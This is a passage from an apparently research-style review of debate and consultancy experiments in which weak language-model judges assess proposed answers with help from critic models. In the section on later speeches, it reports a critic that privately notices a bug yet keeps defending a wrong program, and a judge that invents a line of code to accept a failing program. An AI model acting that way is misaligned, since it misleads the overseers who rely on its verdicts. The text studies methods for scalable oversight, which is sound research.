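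These gains do not seem to come from the judge reading more text. In preliminary programming tests, the researchers used two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Adding the second consultant made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair (p = 0.24) and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points (p = 0.003). Because the judge had to assess two solutions, these tests do not isolate the effect of more text about a single answer.

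The researchers also gave the programming debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, without changing the speeches. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score after debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge did much better with consultancies and with answers alone. The weaker judge seems to have relied on the critic's message for checking it couldn't do itself. Simplifying the weaker judge's prompt also cut the lead, to 7.3 points, so the size of the lead depends partly on the judge's instructions.

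In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of human debaters, pointed out that macro-F1 can favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The reply included an estimate of this effect for the larger Qwen pair on programming. A judge that guessed would score 0.498 if it accepted answers as often as the debate judge, and 0.487 if it accepted them as often as the consultancy judge. That difference accounts for about one point of debate's 14-point lead in macro-F1. Debate also led by 14.3 points on balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers.

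### How much text remained

Elasky and colleagues gave each speech a fixed budget but do not state its size or report average speech lengths. They did not test whether the length of the proposer's answer affected which protocols changed a verdict. They report the total tokens each protocol used. On the puzzles with Claude Opus, answering with only the critic's opening took about 57,000 tokens per problem, compared with 90,000 for a full consultancy. These totals include private reasoning and repeated readings of the same text, so they measure computation rather than transcript length.

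One complete programming debate printed in the paper gives a rough idea of the speech lengths. The critic's opening has about 500 words, including its calculations, and the proposer's two speeches have roughly 450 and 330. The proposer's first speech stops mid-sentence, probably because it reached the budget. If consultants wrote about as much, a full consultancy added more text to the answer than the critic's opening did but helped the judge less.

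Judges checked the answer for themselves more often with the longer transcript in each protocol, but less often when a critic was present. Claude Opus reviewed samples of correct verdicts and labelled whether the judge had done its own checking. For gpt-oss, the rate was 67% with the answer alone and 82% after a consultancy, but 16% with the critic's opening and 31% after a full debate. The weakest Qwen judge showed the same pattern. No person checked the labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

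### Evidence in the later speeches

Elasky and colleagues use the printed debate to show how a critic can help. The task is to find a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejects totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. They report that the critic pointed this out and the judge then found an input on which the program fails.

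The printed transcript does not fit that account well. The critic's opening reports no bugs, and its finished arguments defend the program. The correct minimum appears in what looks like private reasoning that ended up in the critic's first speech after the opening. In that reasoning, the critic notices the error but decides to keep defending the program because its instructions forbid it to change position. The proposer's next speech responds to concerns about the minimum, so the other participants could apparently read this reasoning. If the judge had seen only the critic's opening, it would have seen the critic agree with a wrong answer.

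In a gpt-oss debate, the useful evidence also came late. The critic's final speech correctly pointed out that the program fails on an input of zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge invented a line of code that handled this case and accepted the program. These examples show that later speeches can contain decisive evidence. This is consistent with the averages, which show only that such evidence seldom changed the stronger judges' verdicts.

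### Why hidden stories give a different result

Removing every speech from a QuALITY debate would leave the judge with a question about a story it has never seen. Without any arguments, the model judges in the tests by Khan and colleagues did no better than guessing. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles itself but correctly judged 76% of the proposed answers without reading any speeches. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 62% of the time. The puzzle examples and the proposed grid gave Gemini evidence it could check itself.

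The judges' mistakes differ too. Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts in human-judged consultancies to missing evidence, which a longer transcript can supply. They traced only 14% to a judge who went along with a consultant despite having no plausible evidence. In the puzzle consultancies with Gemini, 96% of the judge's mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, although the judge could compare the answer with the examples.

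Speeches can also make a judge less accurate when it could already answer most questions correctly without them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy changed 11.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts from right to wrong and 3.7% from wrong to right. For debate, the figures were 8.9% and 2.6%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the protocols, even though the debates allowed twice as much argument.

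These experiments differ in the speakers' roles as well as in whether the story is hidden. Speakers in the QuALITY studies usually defend assigned answers, whereas the critic in the larger study by Elasky and colleagues may agree with the proposer. Michael objected that this setup resembles a grading aid more than adversarial debate. To isolate the effect of hiding the story, researchers would need to use the same debates for all judges, hide the story from only some of them, and include judges in both groups who read no speeches.

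Dropping only the later rounds of debate also did little harm in the QuALITY experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues. A judge who cannot see the source needs some speeches, but most of the benefit seems to come from the first ones.
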